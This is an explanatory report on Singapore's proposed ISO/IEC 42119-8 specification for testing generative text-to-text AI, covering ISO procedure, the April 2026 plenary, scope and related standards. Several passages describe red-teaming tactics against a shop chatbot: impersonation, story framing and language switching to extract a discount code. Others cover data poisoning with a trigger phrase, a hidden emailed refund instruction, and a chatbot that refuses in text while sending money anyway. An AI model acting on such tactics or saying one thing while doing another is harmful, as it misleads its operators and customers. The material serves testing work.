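# Singapore's proposed ISO standard for testing generative AI (ISO/IEC 42119-8)

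## What did Singapore propose, and what does a reader need to know first?

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a planned international document on how to test generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. On 20 April 2026, two Singaporean government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Enterprise Singapore, announced that Singapore had proposed it. According to their press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the document is meant to standardise approaches to benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of inputs and scoring the outputs, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. The agencies made the announcement at the start of a five-day meeting in Singapore of the committee that writes international AI standards, where more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were to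 discuss the proposal.

The hope is that organisations could replicate and compare one another's test results, Tao (2026) explained in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*. Tao also noted that the standard was "yet to be confirmed".

ISO's project page lists the proposed document as a Technical Specification, a type of document for subjects still in development. This is more modest than the international standard for generative AI systems described in the press release. The specification's title refers to "prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI", which take written instructions and return written output. That includes chatbots but not image generators. The document is called Part 8 for short because it is the eighth in a series on testing AI.

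### The bodies behind the number

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each member country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, called JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. According to ISO's committee page, SC 42 was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat.

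The rulebook *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives each country one vote in a joint committee, however many experts it sends. A national body represents the country, casts its vote and chooses how involved to be. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute to meetings. An observer, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. A national body that doesn't join the committee can still vote on drafts of full International Standards.

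Standards are drafted in working groups, which are small teams of experts with a particular task. For example, SC 42's Working Group 1 handles foundational standards, according to the German national body, DIN. Experts appointed by a P-member serve in a personal capacity, whereas delegates at a plenary meeting speak for their country. Working groups proceed by consensus, which in ISO and IEC usage means the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues and does not require unanimity.

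Singapore has limited control over the standard it proposed. The proposer nominates the project leader and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. After the committee accepts the project, the leader must set aside any national position, and experts from other countries can rewrite the text.

### What makes a Technical Specification different

An International Standard, the system's core product, sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics on which countries broadly agree. A Technical Specification covers work that is still under technical development or on which agreement is not yet possible. According to ISO's help pages, committees publish one for immediate use and to collect feedback, intending that it may later become an International Standard. It can contain requirements, so a Technical Specification on testing could state what a tester must do to claim to have followed it.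 A Technical Report only provides information, such as survey data or a description of the state of the art. Under ISO/IEC rules, it cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

The three types also face different votes before publication.

| | International Standard | Technical Specification | Technical Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may vote | All national bodies | P-members of the committee | P-members of the committee |
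| Approval rule | At least two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | At least two-thirds of P-member votes in favour | More than half of P-member votes in favour |
| Ballots | 12 weeks on the enquiry draft, then usually six weeks on the final draft | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |

Abstentions are not counted, nor are votes against that come without supporting comments. If 30 P-members cast votes that count and nobody else votes, a Technical Report needs 16 votes in favour, a Technical Specification needs 20, and an International Standard needs 23. An International Standard would fail with 22 votes in favour because, although that is more than two-thirds, the eight votes against are more than a quarter of the total. Countries outside the committee can also cast votes that count against an International Standard, but not against a Technical Specification.

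Because a Technical Specification has to meet a lower bar, it can appear sooner, which suits a field where methods are still changing, but it is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement. The rules even allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

### From proposal to publication

ISO's web pages show a project's progress with a four-digit code. The first two digits give the stage and the last two give the step within it. ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* lists the steps as 00 for registration, 20 for the start of the main action, 60 for its completion, and numbers in the nineties for a decision, such as 98 to abandon the project or 99 to proceed.

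A project starts with a new work item proposal (stage 10), sometimes after an optional preliminary stage in which a committee explores an immature idea. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal, though the committee's chair can shorten this to eight. To be accepted, it needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts, so that approved projects have people to do the work. The code 10.60 means only that voting has closed. The result appears as 10.99 if the project is approved or 10.98 if it is rejected.

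A project reaches code 20.00 when the committee enters it, once approved, in its work programme. ISO then labels it an "approved work item", or AWI, until there is a working draft. In June 2026, ISO's page for Part 8 showed this code and label, and all votes on the text were still to come.

During the preparatory stage (20), the working group writes and revises its working draft until the experts agree. The text may then go to the whole committee as a committee draft (stage 30), normally for eight weeks of comments. That step is optional for a Technical Specification. An International Standard then goes to a vote of all national bodies at the enquiry stage (40), and usually to a second vote at the approval stage (50). A Technical Specification skips the enquiry stage and needs only one ballot, at stage 50, unless the committee then makes technical changes and has to vote again. A published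 document has the code 60.60.

ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its committees that, from 5 October 2026, a project must reach the approval stage within 36 months or face automatic cancellation. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, but a Technical Specification cannot get any. This deadline and the voting rules above come from a new edition of the Directives. National bodies voted on the proposal for Part 8 in 2025, under the previous edition.

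### What counts as a generative AI system

ISO and IEC published their common AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, and it needed new terms for generative AI. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), defines a generative AI system as an "AI system based on techniques and models that aim to generate new content". National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025, and its wording can change until publication.

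Under a note to the definition, "new" includes new ways of expressing existing information, whether it comes from the user's input, the data used to build the model or an outside source. A program that summarises a contract therefore meets the definition, even though it adds no facts. So does a shop's customer-service chatbot that looks up the returns policy and rephrases it in a friendly sentence.

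The draft amendment also defines a "prompt" as input that provides overarching instructions on how to process the input, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything a user types. For the shop, a prompt could be a standing instruction to answer politely and only about the shop's own products.

The definition covers systems, and a system is more than its model. The shop's chatbot probably runs on another company's large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text). The shop has added its own instructions, its policy documents and perhaps a filter for bad language. A Korean newspaper report, *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* (정, 2026), quotes the head of AIDX, a Singaporean testing company, as saying that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service. AIDX sells such tests and has an interest in saying so, but the point is easy to confirm. If two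 shops use the same model and one has loaded last year's returns policy, only that shop's customers will get wrong answers about returns.

### Why ordinary software tests fit badly

A conventional software test supplies an input and compares the output with the one correct result. If a customer puts $40 of goods in an online basket and applies a 10% discount, the checkout must show $36. It will show the same total every time, so one passing test is enough for that case until somebody changes the code.

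Suppose a customer asks the chatbot, "Can I still return shoes I bought three weeks ago?", and the shop allows 30 days. "Yes, you have 30 days" and "Of course, you have just over a week left" are both good answers, and there are thousands more. A test that compares the reply with one stored sentence will fail nearly all of them. A looser test that searches for the words "30 days" would pass "Sorry, we only accept returns after 30 days", which is wrong. An evaluator therefore has to judge what the reply means. The evaluator may be a person, a more elaborate rule or another AI model, and each makes mistakes, so any test result partly reflects the evaluator.

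The second difficulty is that the chatbot may give different answers to the same question. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and in the usual settings the software then picks one partly by chance. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the substance does too, and the same customer gets "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday. The shop can reduce the randomness for the test, but unless it does the same for customers, it will have tested a slightly different system from the one they use.

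One correct answer from a chatbot proves little. Suppose it gets the returns question wrong once in 20 tries on average, and that each try is independent. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one try and about 40% for ten, so a tester who asks ten times is more likely than not to see no errors. It takes 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Repeated testing gives an estimated failure rate, with some uncertainty. Whether that rate is acceptable is a separate judgement. A muddled answer about shoes may be tolerable one time in 20, but disclosing another customer's address that often is clearly not.

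### Benchmarking and red teaming the shop's chatbot

Benchmarking handles this variety by using the same questions and pass criteria each time. The shop might write 200 typical customer questions and decide in advance what a satisfactory answer to each must include. It then puts the questions to the chatbot and counts the passes. If 184 answers pass, the score is 92%. When the supplier updates the model, the shop can run the same questions again to see whether the score has changed, though a small change could be due to chance. Commercial collections are much larger. 정 reports that AIDX's full database has about 10,000 test cases, and that its platform sorts them by area of risk, such as threatening content, cultural bias or personal information.

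A fixed list contains only the questions its writers thought of, but customers can type anything, and some will be trying to cause trouble.

In red teaming, a tester looks for failures that the list doesn't cover. She might tell the chatbot that she is the store manager, has lost her login and urgently needs the staff discount code. If it refuses, she might ask for a short story in which a shop assistant reads the code aloud, or repeat the request in another language. She bases each attempt on the previous reply and stops when one works or time runs out. She records each failure and how to reproduce it, so the shop knows what to repair.

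That freedom makes the results hard to compare. An experienced tester with a week will find more failures than a beginner with an afternoon, even if both test the same chatbot. IMDA and EnterpriseSG want the new document to improve reproducibility, meaning that a repeated test gives the same result, and comparability, meaning that results from different testers or systems can be judged against each other. Sharing the questions and scoring criteria is a first step for a benchmark, but a red-teaming exercise has no list of questions to share beforehand, because the questions depend on the tester and on the system's replies.

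## What happened at the April 2026 meeting, and how far has the project got?

National bodies had finished voting on the proposal for Part 8 ten months before Singapore announced it. ISO's list of new proposals for March 2025 shows that the vote opened on 17 March and closed on 9 June, the normal 12-week period (ISO, 2025). The Serbian standards institute (ISS) gives 10 June as the closing date on its project page, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*.

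The proposal evidently passed, since DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German page for the project, labels it an approved work item and gives 12 September 2025 as the start of the work. Neither page gives the vote count or explains the three months between the end of voting and the start of the work. ISO's page still listed the project at stage 20.00 in June 2026.

### Why reports date the proposal to April 2026

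In their press release of 20 April 2026, IMDA and EnterpriseSG wrote that Singapore "has put forward" a new standard, but did not say when. They linked to ISO's page for the project, which shows its history, but a reader who skipped the link could think Singapore made the proposal that day. MLex's headline, *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026), is in the present tense. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2026), an entry in a database of technology policy, records 20 April 2026 as the date IMDA proposed the standard.

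The project was already under way when Singapore publicised it on 20 April 2026, at a meeting it was hosting. The formal proposal had gone to a vote 13 months earlier, and DIN had listed Part 8 as an approved work item by 12 February 2026.

By the April meeting, members had already decided that they wanted the project, but they had yet to settle what the text should contain. A new proposal would still have needed that first decision, which matters when estimating when the document will appear. Tao's remark that the standard was "yet to be confirmed" was therefore true only of the text.

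### Who proposed it and who leads it

Singapore's claim to have made the original proposal rests on its own statements. The fullest public version is BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page on which the British national body invited comments. It gives the scope and justification but does not name the proposer or project leader. ISO's list names only the committee's manager, Heather Benko of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and the group that would do the drafting.

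None of these records contradicts the claim that Singapore wrote the proposal. The justification mentions Moonshot, a Singaporean tool for testing language models, but it also mentions Inspect, a British tool, and a red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, so the examples alone don't identify the author.

The proposer nominates a project leader on a form that circulates inside the committee. SC 42's resolutions sometimes name the nominee too, as they did for another project in October 2024, but no public document names the nominee for Part 8.

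Joint Working Group 2, which SC 42 shares with SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering, is drafting the standard. Adam Smith of the AIQI Consortium is the group's convenor and runs its meetings. The group has several projects, and the convenor doesn't have to lead any of them.

### The week in Singapore

The 17th SC 42 plenary was held in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. IMDA and EnterpriseSG organised it, and it was the committee's first in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) region. Singapore had also hosted SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), from 5 to 9 May 2025, while the vote on Part 8 was still open.

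The agencies expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including delegations from the US, China, Japan, Germany and France. They published these figures on the first day of the meeting, so the numbers are forecasts rather than attendance counts.

Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reported on the opening day's speeches. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described testing and assurance as a key gap in the current global framework. He and Choy Sauw Kook, the director-general of EnterpriseSG, wanted standards written sooner. Choy added that a standard's impact depends on how many organisations adopt it. Officials also called for emerging economies to take a larger part, so that standards would reflect a wider range of uses.

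The hosts arranged three events around the plenary, including a foundation course in AI standards for ASEAN member states, run with ANSI, and an ISO-organised workshop on how governments can use the main ISO/IEC standards on AI. The workshop was the third in a global series and was for national standards bodies and AI policymakers from 15 countries.

The third event was the AI Assurance Exchange on 21 April, organised by the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary for AI testing. More than 250 people attended, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026). Wael William Diab, the chair of SC 42, gave a keynote speech, as did Smith and David Filip, who runs the committee's working group on trustworthiness and works for Huawei's research centre in Ireland.

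The panel on gaps in AI standards had the best-known names:

- Esther Tetruashvily of OpenAI
- Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind
- Qing An of Alibaba
- Jesse Dunietz of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded

They discussed where existing standards help, and what testing and joint work should come before a formal standard. A second panel, with speakers from Australia, Korea, the Philippines and Singapore, considered whether shared standards could make it easier to offer an AI system in several countries. In the last panel, speakers from IBM, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and Singapore's Changi General Hospital joined Smith to discuss how to keep tests both rigorous and practical for the organisations that run them.

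American and Chinese developers whose products Part 8 might cover were therefore on the same stage during the plenary week. Their presence suggests interest in AI standards but does not amount to support for this one. The Exchange had no power over the project, and Part 8 does not appear in the foundation's account of the day.

### What a plenary decides

A plenary manages the committee's list of projects. It does not draft standards, and approving a Technical Specification for publication takes a separate ballot.

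The October 2024 plenary in Versailles shows how the committee and its working groups divide the work. Filip's *Opening Plenary Report* (2024) listed what his working group wanted from the meeting, including a vote on a new Technical Specification, a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. In a resolution, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) agreed, asking the committee manager to start a 12-week ballot and supporting Yongju Park of Korea as project editor. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. Filip's group would write the text only if national bodies approved the project in that ballot.

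Plenaries also take decisions that need no such ballot, such as changing a project's title. In Seoul in April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered a preliminary project on auditing AI management systems and asked its manager to call for experts. The committee's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) lists new studies from the October 2023 meeting, including one on guidance for generative AI applications, and five new liaisons with other organisations.

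The April 2026 plenary could have given Part 8 a new editor, a different title or more time, but it could not have adopted the document. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported after the meeting that the document "was discussed" there, but the sentence is almost identical to one in the press release, with the tense changed. It is therefore weak evidence that a discussion took place, and it doesn't show what anyone decided.

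The April resolutions do not appear to be public, and the DIN and ISO project pages show no sign that the plenary took a decision on Part 8. DIN's entry had the same title, document type and status on 10 July 2026 as on 12 February. ISO's description of the scope in June 2026 was word for word the one members had voted on a year earlier.

### Progress since the meeting

The latest dated record of the project's status is from July, when DIN's page still listed Part 8 as an approved work item.

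It is unclear how much of the text existed by then. ISO's project page includes the line "A working group has prepared a draft." This fits poorly with the label "approved work item", which is for projects without a working draft. The line may be standard wording for every project at this stage, or it may refer to the proposer's own first draft or outline. Either way, it doesn't show that the experts had agreed on anything.

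ISO has put Part 8 on a 24-month track. In ISO's list for June 2025 (ISO, 2025), newly approved Technical Specifications have a "limit date" that depends on their track, such as 18 months after approval for a document on innovation management and 36 months for one on ultrasonic testing. If Part 8 follows the same pattern, and if DIN's start date is the right one to count from, its limit date is in September 2027 and ISO's new 36-month rule on automatic cancellation would apply a year later. The June list also gives Part 8 a target date of 1 November 2025, with no explanation of what was due then.

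These dates are limits rather than forecasts, and ISO can extend them by moving a project to a longer track. At the Versailles plenary, Filip's working group asked to move one document from a 24-month track to a 36-month one, and another from 18 months to 36. A similar change would push Part 8's limit date into 2028.

The project attracted little official comment in the weeks after the plenary. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) did not include Part 8 among the highlights of its own plenary, held in São Paulo from 4 to 8 May, though it would have had little reason to, since subcommittees run their own projects. On 7 July, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, told a meeting on AI governance in Geneva that Singapore was partnering with ISO and IEC to standardise the testing of generative AI (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global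 Dialogue*). That describes the project's stage better than "proposed" does, because by then Singapore no longer had sole control of the text.

SC 42 holds two plenaries a year, recently in April and October, so the next was due in about October 2026. The project may have advanced since July.

### Who gets to take part

Critics of international standards work argue that it favours those who can pay to take part. ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their documents, so experts need an employer or government to cover their time, often for years, and their travel to places such as Seoul, Versailles and Singapore. Online meetings reduce only the travel costs. A large technology company can treat all this as a business expense, and may gain from a standard that matches what it already does. A consumer group with three staff, or a standards body in a poor country, may not be able to afford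 it.

Each country has one vote, which protects small delegations when a text comes to a ballot, but less so while experts are writing it. A country that sends nobody to the working group has no one to object to a bad clause or suggest a better one. By the time of the ballot, it can mostly just vote yes or no and add comments. A country with one expert can still follow only a few of SC 42's projects, since the committee had 39 active in October 2023, including 15 added within the past year.

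No public list shows which countries attended the April plenary, but the parent committee, JTC 1, publishes attendance lists for its own meetings. Its São Paulo list has 25 participating members and one observer, Peru. Twelve of the 25 were in the European Union, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries, and Singapore was the only member of ASEAN. The liaison organisations were other standards bodies and committees and the European Commission, and none was a consumer group, trade union or human rights organisation.

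The list for the 2025 meeting in Singapore is longer, with at least 29 participating members, including Ecuador, Indonesia, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, and six observers, including Ethiopia and Rwanda. None of the six countries named here was on the list for São Paulo. The lists don't show whether the location, financial help or the agenda made the difference. They also cover all of JTC 1, whose work ranges from programming languages to data centres, so they are only a rough guide to attendance at SC 42.

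Civil society was equally hard to find among the named speakers at the AI Assurance Exchange, who came from companies, government agencies, standards committees, industry and research bodies, and one hospital. European trade unions follow the parallel work of Europe's AI standards committee, and the European Trade Union Confederation covers it in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but this doesn't give them a seat in the group drafting Part 8.

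Low participation could affect the content of a document on testing chatbots. An expert from a country with several widely spoken languages is likely to ask whether a system that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Khmer or Tagalog. An expert from a small firm might object to a requirement for repeated expert testing that only large companies could afford. Other experts can raise these points, but they have less reason to think of them.

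The system is arguably more open than its attendance lists suggest, because people can take part through their national body without joining an international meeting. BSI, for example, put the proposal for Part 8 online with a comment form. A national AI committee represents Singapore in SC 42, and IMDA names the committee's co-chairs as Gerry Chng of the accounting firm KPMG and Koo Seng Meng of AI Singapore, a national research programme. But these routes help only where the national body is active in SC 42 and has people who know the subject.

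The training in Singapore was aimed at that problem. ANSI was a sensible partner for the course because, as SC 42's secretariat, it knows how the committee works. ISO's workshop had a similar purpose. Singapore also has a continuing regional role as the lead country for AI in ASEAN's working group on digital trade standards.

A course can teach people to comment on a draft or prepare for a ballot, but they also need someone to pay their salaries for the years a project takes. The agencies' announcement didn't give the number of trainees or mention any funding for them to join working groups afterwards. The São Paulo meeting, ten days after the plenary ended, came too soon to show any effect of the training. A better test will be whether more ASEAN countries send experts to Joint Working Group 2 while the text of Part 8 can still change, and whether they vote when it reaches a ballot.

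## What would the document cover, and is it the first of its kind?

In 2025, national bodies voted on ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which consists of a three-sentence scope and a longer justification. The scope sets the subject of Part 8. The experts drafting Part 8 have more freedom to depart from the justification, which explained the project to voters and won't be part of the document.

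### What the scope includes

Part 8 is to provide "definitions, concepts, requirements and guidance" on assessing prompt-based text-to-text systems. The requirements matter most, because a tester can ignore guidance and still claim to have followed the document. Clear requirements would let a shop that pays for a test of its chatbot check the testing company's claim against them. The published text does not show which topics will get requirements and which only guidance.

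The justification lists chatbots, summarisers, recommender systems and code generators, in fields such as online retail, healthcare, finance and employment. The document would therefore cover a tool that drafts letters to job applicants. It would also cover a programming assistant, because code is text.

The scope refers to "quality assessment (which encompasses safety)". Part 8 would therefore treat safety as part of quality, although people often use "quality" for good answers and "safety" for the absence of harmful ones. Under this definition, the shop's chatbot would fail on quality if it gave the wrong returns deadline or disclosed another customer's address. The justification also lists both kinds of risk, including hallucination (fluent but false statements), toxic language, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data.

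The proposal uses the definition of quality in ISO/IEC 25059, a standard that lists the characteristics of a good AI system and is adapted from an older list for ordinary software. The adaptation changed the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects. For example, a chatbot may still be useful if it answers 2% of questions badly, although a checkout that got 2% of totals wrong would be broken. Part 8 is meant to explain in more detail how to assess these characteristics.

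Red teaming is the only testing method that the scope names, although IMDA and EnterpriseSG gave benchmarking and red teaming equal weight in the press release. The justification calls red teaming one of the key approaches and benchmarking a complementary one. The document would "draw connections" between them and describe the advantages and limitations of each. It would rely on what SC 42 has already written about benchmarking, so much of the benchmarking guidance may be in other documents.

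The scope also includes methods for analysing and interpreting results, because the same score can support different conclusions. If the shop's chatbot passes 184 of 200 questions, the 16 failures may be spread across many subjects or may all concern refunds. If they all concern refunds, the shop could keep the chatbot and send refund questions to its staff.

Lastly, Part 8 is to set out "best practices for documentation". A good record would let another tester repeat the work and let a customer see what the first tester left out.

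### What it leaves out

The title excludes systems that work with images or sound, such as a shop chatbot that examines a customer's photo of a damaged shoe. Some systems fall partly within the scope. For example, a telephone assistant may turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read the reply aloud. A tester could apply Part 8 to the language model step, but would not learn whether the assistant had transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty".

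The other exclusions appear only in the justification. It limits red teaming to "prompt-based attacks", in which a person or another AI model tries to cause a failure by writing to the system. The reason given is that governments and industry mostly do red teaming this way. Wider cybersecurity testing is out, and the text names two techniques as examples:

- Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to build a model. An attacker might plant text that makes the model recommend a certain brand whenever a customer uses a particular phrase.
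- Model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model to reconstruct information about the data its developers trained it on.

This excludes methods of attack, but not the harm they cause. Disclosure of sensitive data is on the list of risks, so Part 8 would cover testing whether a chatbot can be talked into revealing an address. It would probably not cover testing whether the same address can be reconstructed by model inversion. A system could therefore do well in a Part 8 assessment and still be vulnerable to a serious data leak.

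A separate project, ISO/IEC 27090, deals with such attacks. *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal from China's national body, SAC, describes 27090 as guidance on security threats to AI systems, including how to detect and mitigate them. A company worried about both kinds of attack would need both documents.

### The unclear case of agents

Neither the scope nor the justification mentions agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, for example by sending emails or running programs.

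If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, the language model still writes only text, but the shop's software carries out some of that text as commands. The chatbot could count as a text-to-text system with an extra feature, or as a system whose output is a refund, which would put it outside Part 8. Code generators raise the same problem, because the justification includes systems that write code but doesn't address those that also run it.

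If Part 8 does apply, the tester needs to know whether to judge only the chatbot's reply or also its actions. The chatbot might write "Sorry, I can't refund that order" and then send the money anyway, and an evaluator who read only the reply would record a pass.

The limit to "prompt-based attacks" is also hard to apply here. A dishonest customer could email the shop hidden instructions to issue a refund, which the chatbot then reads as part of its work. It is unclear whether this counts, because the attack consists entirely of text but the attacker has typed nothing into the chatbot.

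Someone in SC 42 had probably thought of agents despite the omission, since SAC named them in 2024 among the applications that generated content could support. The working group could still explicitly include or exclude them, and whether it does so will affect how long the document stays useful.

### Objectives instead of numbers

According to the justification, the document would be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification". It would set out the main concerns that an assessment must address, including the range of things tested and how outputs are judged. It would not directly provide quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts.

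The two clauses below show the difference. Both are invented, and neither comes from any draft of Part 8.

An invented objective clause:

> For each risk, the tester shall use prompts that are varied and numerous enough to support the conclusion, and shall record the reasons for this choice.

An invented numerical clause:

> For each risk, the tester shall use at least 500 prompts. The system passes if no more than 1% of the outputs fail.

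Under the numerical clause, the shop has to write 500 prompts about returns and another 500 about privacy, even if it is short of time. Anyone who reads the result knows how large the test was. But the shop could meet the requirement with 500 rewordings of one easy question, and its chatbot would pass even if it disclosed five customers' addresses. A privacy specialist who spent a week on 60 carefully designed prompts would not meet the requirement.

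Under the objective clause, the shop could use 2,000 prompts on privacy and 100 on politeness, provided it explained why. It could also hire the specialist. But a careless tester could write 20 prompts, add a paragraph of reasons and call that enough. Somebody would then have to judge whether the reasons were good, and two competent people might disagree.

The main argument for leaving numbers out is that the right number depends on the system. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (Technical Report 42106, 2026) gives the example of two systems that estimate people's disposable income. A company uses a simple model to choose which advertisements to show. A bank uses a large neural network to decide who gets a housing loan. A mistake by the company's model wastes an advertisement, while a mistake by the bank's may mean a family loses a home,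 so it would be odd to set the same target for both.

SC 42 reviewed existing frameworks for matching the level of benchmarking to a system's complexity and likely social impact, and found gaps in them. The drafters of Part 8 therefore have no settled formula for turning a level of risk into a number of prompts. Any figure they chose would be partly arbitrary, and experts from more than a dozen countries would have to agree on it.

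A minimum number of attempts is also a poor requirement for red teaming. A tester who changes her approach after each reply may make 40 attempts that amount to one long attack, while an automated tool can send thousands of nearly identical prompts in an hour. The tool would meet the minimum more easily, even if the tester found the more serious problem.

The approach is consistent with the rest of the series. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), uses a system's risks to identify suitable tests.

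Still, vagueness is a problem, mainly for people who know little about testing. A large bank can employ someone to decide whether a tester's reasons are convincing, but a small shop probably cannot, and would find a rule such as "at least 500 prompts" much easier to check. A compromise would be to put worked examples with numbers in an annex as guidance, which would give small organisations a starting point without binding anyone.

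### Can results be compared without numbers?

IMDA and EnterpriseSG promised that Part 8 would make results more reproducible and comparable. The justification includes much the same promise, in the paragraph that also rules out a minimum number of prompts.

Suppose two laboratories test the shop's chatbot for privacy failures, the first with 50 prompts and the second with 2,000, and neither finds any. If the prompts were independent and typical of real use, each laboratory can calculate the highest plausible failure rate. With no failures in *n* prompts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 5.8% for the first laboratory and 0.15% for the second. Both would report "no failures found" and could satisfy the invented objective clause, but the second result is far stronger evidence that failures are rare.

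A customer can see the difference if the reports state how many prompts the laboratories used. Comparability therefore depends more on whether Part 8 makes testers disclose their number of prompts than on whether it sets one. The same is true of reproducibility, because a second tester needs the first one's prompts, settings and pass criteria to repeat a test, whether or not a standard set them. A standard can require testers to report these details without prescribing them.

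The promise of "best practices for documentation" is a little worrying because the phrase suggests guidance. If the documentation clauses are only recommendations, a laboratory could claim to follow Part 8 and still leave out the number of prompts.

Good documentation would let readers understand how two results differ, but it would not make the scores suitable for a ranking. Two testers could follow an objective-driven document, choose prompts of very different difficulty and get different scores for the same chatbot. A minimum of 500 prompts would not solve this, because tests of the same size can still differ in difficulty. A fair ranking requires the same prompts and the same way of judging the replies.

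Part 8 could still adopt standard formulas for calculating scores without setting a minimum score. The justification proposes "normative references" to ISO/IEC 23282, a draft standard on evaluating language systems, which would make some or all of that draft's content a requirement of Part 8. A hospital group or a bank regulator could then set its own minimum, based on the consequences of a failure in its field. Results would be easier to compare within that field, though not between fields.

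The officials' promise is therefore realistic for test methods and reports, provided that disclosure becomes a requirement. It is much less realistic for scores.

### Related ISO/IEC documents

Part 8 is one of several SC 42 documents relevant to testing generative AI. The table gives the latest dated status found in public records for eight of the others.

| Document | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
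| 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Technical Specification | Published November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation of AI systems | Technical Specification | Second final draft, at the approval stage since 6 February 2026 |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming of all types of AI system | Technical Specification | Approved work item since 15 April 2025 |
| 23282 | Evaluation of systems that process human language | International Standard | Enquiry draft; Finnish comment period ended 4 November 2026 |
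| 42106 | Matching benchmarking to a system's complexity and use | Technical Report | Published July 2026 |
| 25059 | Characteristics that make up the quality of an AI system | International Standard | Published June 2023; enquiry vote on a second edition has closed |
| 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI systems | Technical Specification | Committee draft, under study since 8 May 2026 |
| 25590 | Measuring the quality of generative AI output | International Standard | Approved work item, in a record dated 3 February 2026 |

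A company could use 25568 to list the risks of its chatbot and choose safeguards, then use Part 8 to test whether the safeguards work. Part 2 is more general than Part 8. The contents list in its final draft includes tests of data quality, tests of models, measures of test coverage and an example risk assessment. The justification for Part 8 argues that such guidance, which applies to any type of AI, doesn't explain how to assess a text-to-text system in particular.

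The boundary with 25590 is less clear. BIS's *Guidance for Output Data Quality of Generative AI Application*, a draft proposal form on the Indian standards body's website, lists fabricated, biased or harmful content and privacy violations as poor output. Part 8 would deal with most of the same problems. Unlike Part 8, 25590 is meant to give "macro-level guidance" to people with any level of technical expertise, including users and regulators, and its outline also covers images and video.

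Even the word "benchmark" may cause confusion. In AI research it usually means a set of test questions, but 42106 defines it as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". If the shop wants its chatbot to pass 95% of 200 questions, an AI researcher would call the questions the benchmark, whereas under this definition the benchmark is the 95% target. The justification names 42106 as a source for its concepts of benchmarking, so the drafters will have to make clear which meaning they intend.

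Much of the material that Part 8 builds on was unfinished when members voted. The scope describes 23282 and 42119-7 as "existing standards", but 42119-7 entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, four weeks after voting on Part 8 opened, according to its ISO/IEC project record, *Red teaming*. The other, 23282, was still a draft in autumn 2026.

The justification also refers to two "existing standards" on testing AI, 42119-2 and 17847, although neither had been published at the time. An ISO/IEC record for 17847 has the same scope, word for word, as 42119-3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, so the committee evidently renumbered the project.

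Part 8 could take years to complete, judging by the history of 42119-3, a document of the same type. SC 42 registered that project, under its old number, in November 2022. The first final draft, ISO/IEC (2025), went back to the committee in October 2025, and a second reached the approval stage in February 2026, more than three years after registration.

### Overlap with 23282 and the red-teaming project

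The proposal's justification acknowledges an overlap with 23282, a standard on natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers) that already includes the systems Part 8 is aimed at. DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) states that its purpose is to measure the quality of a system's results to assess its "functional suitability", or how well it does the job its users need done. It covers quantitative metrics and other methods, with requirements on how to apply the metrics.

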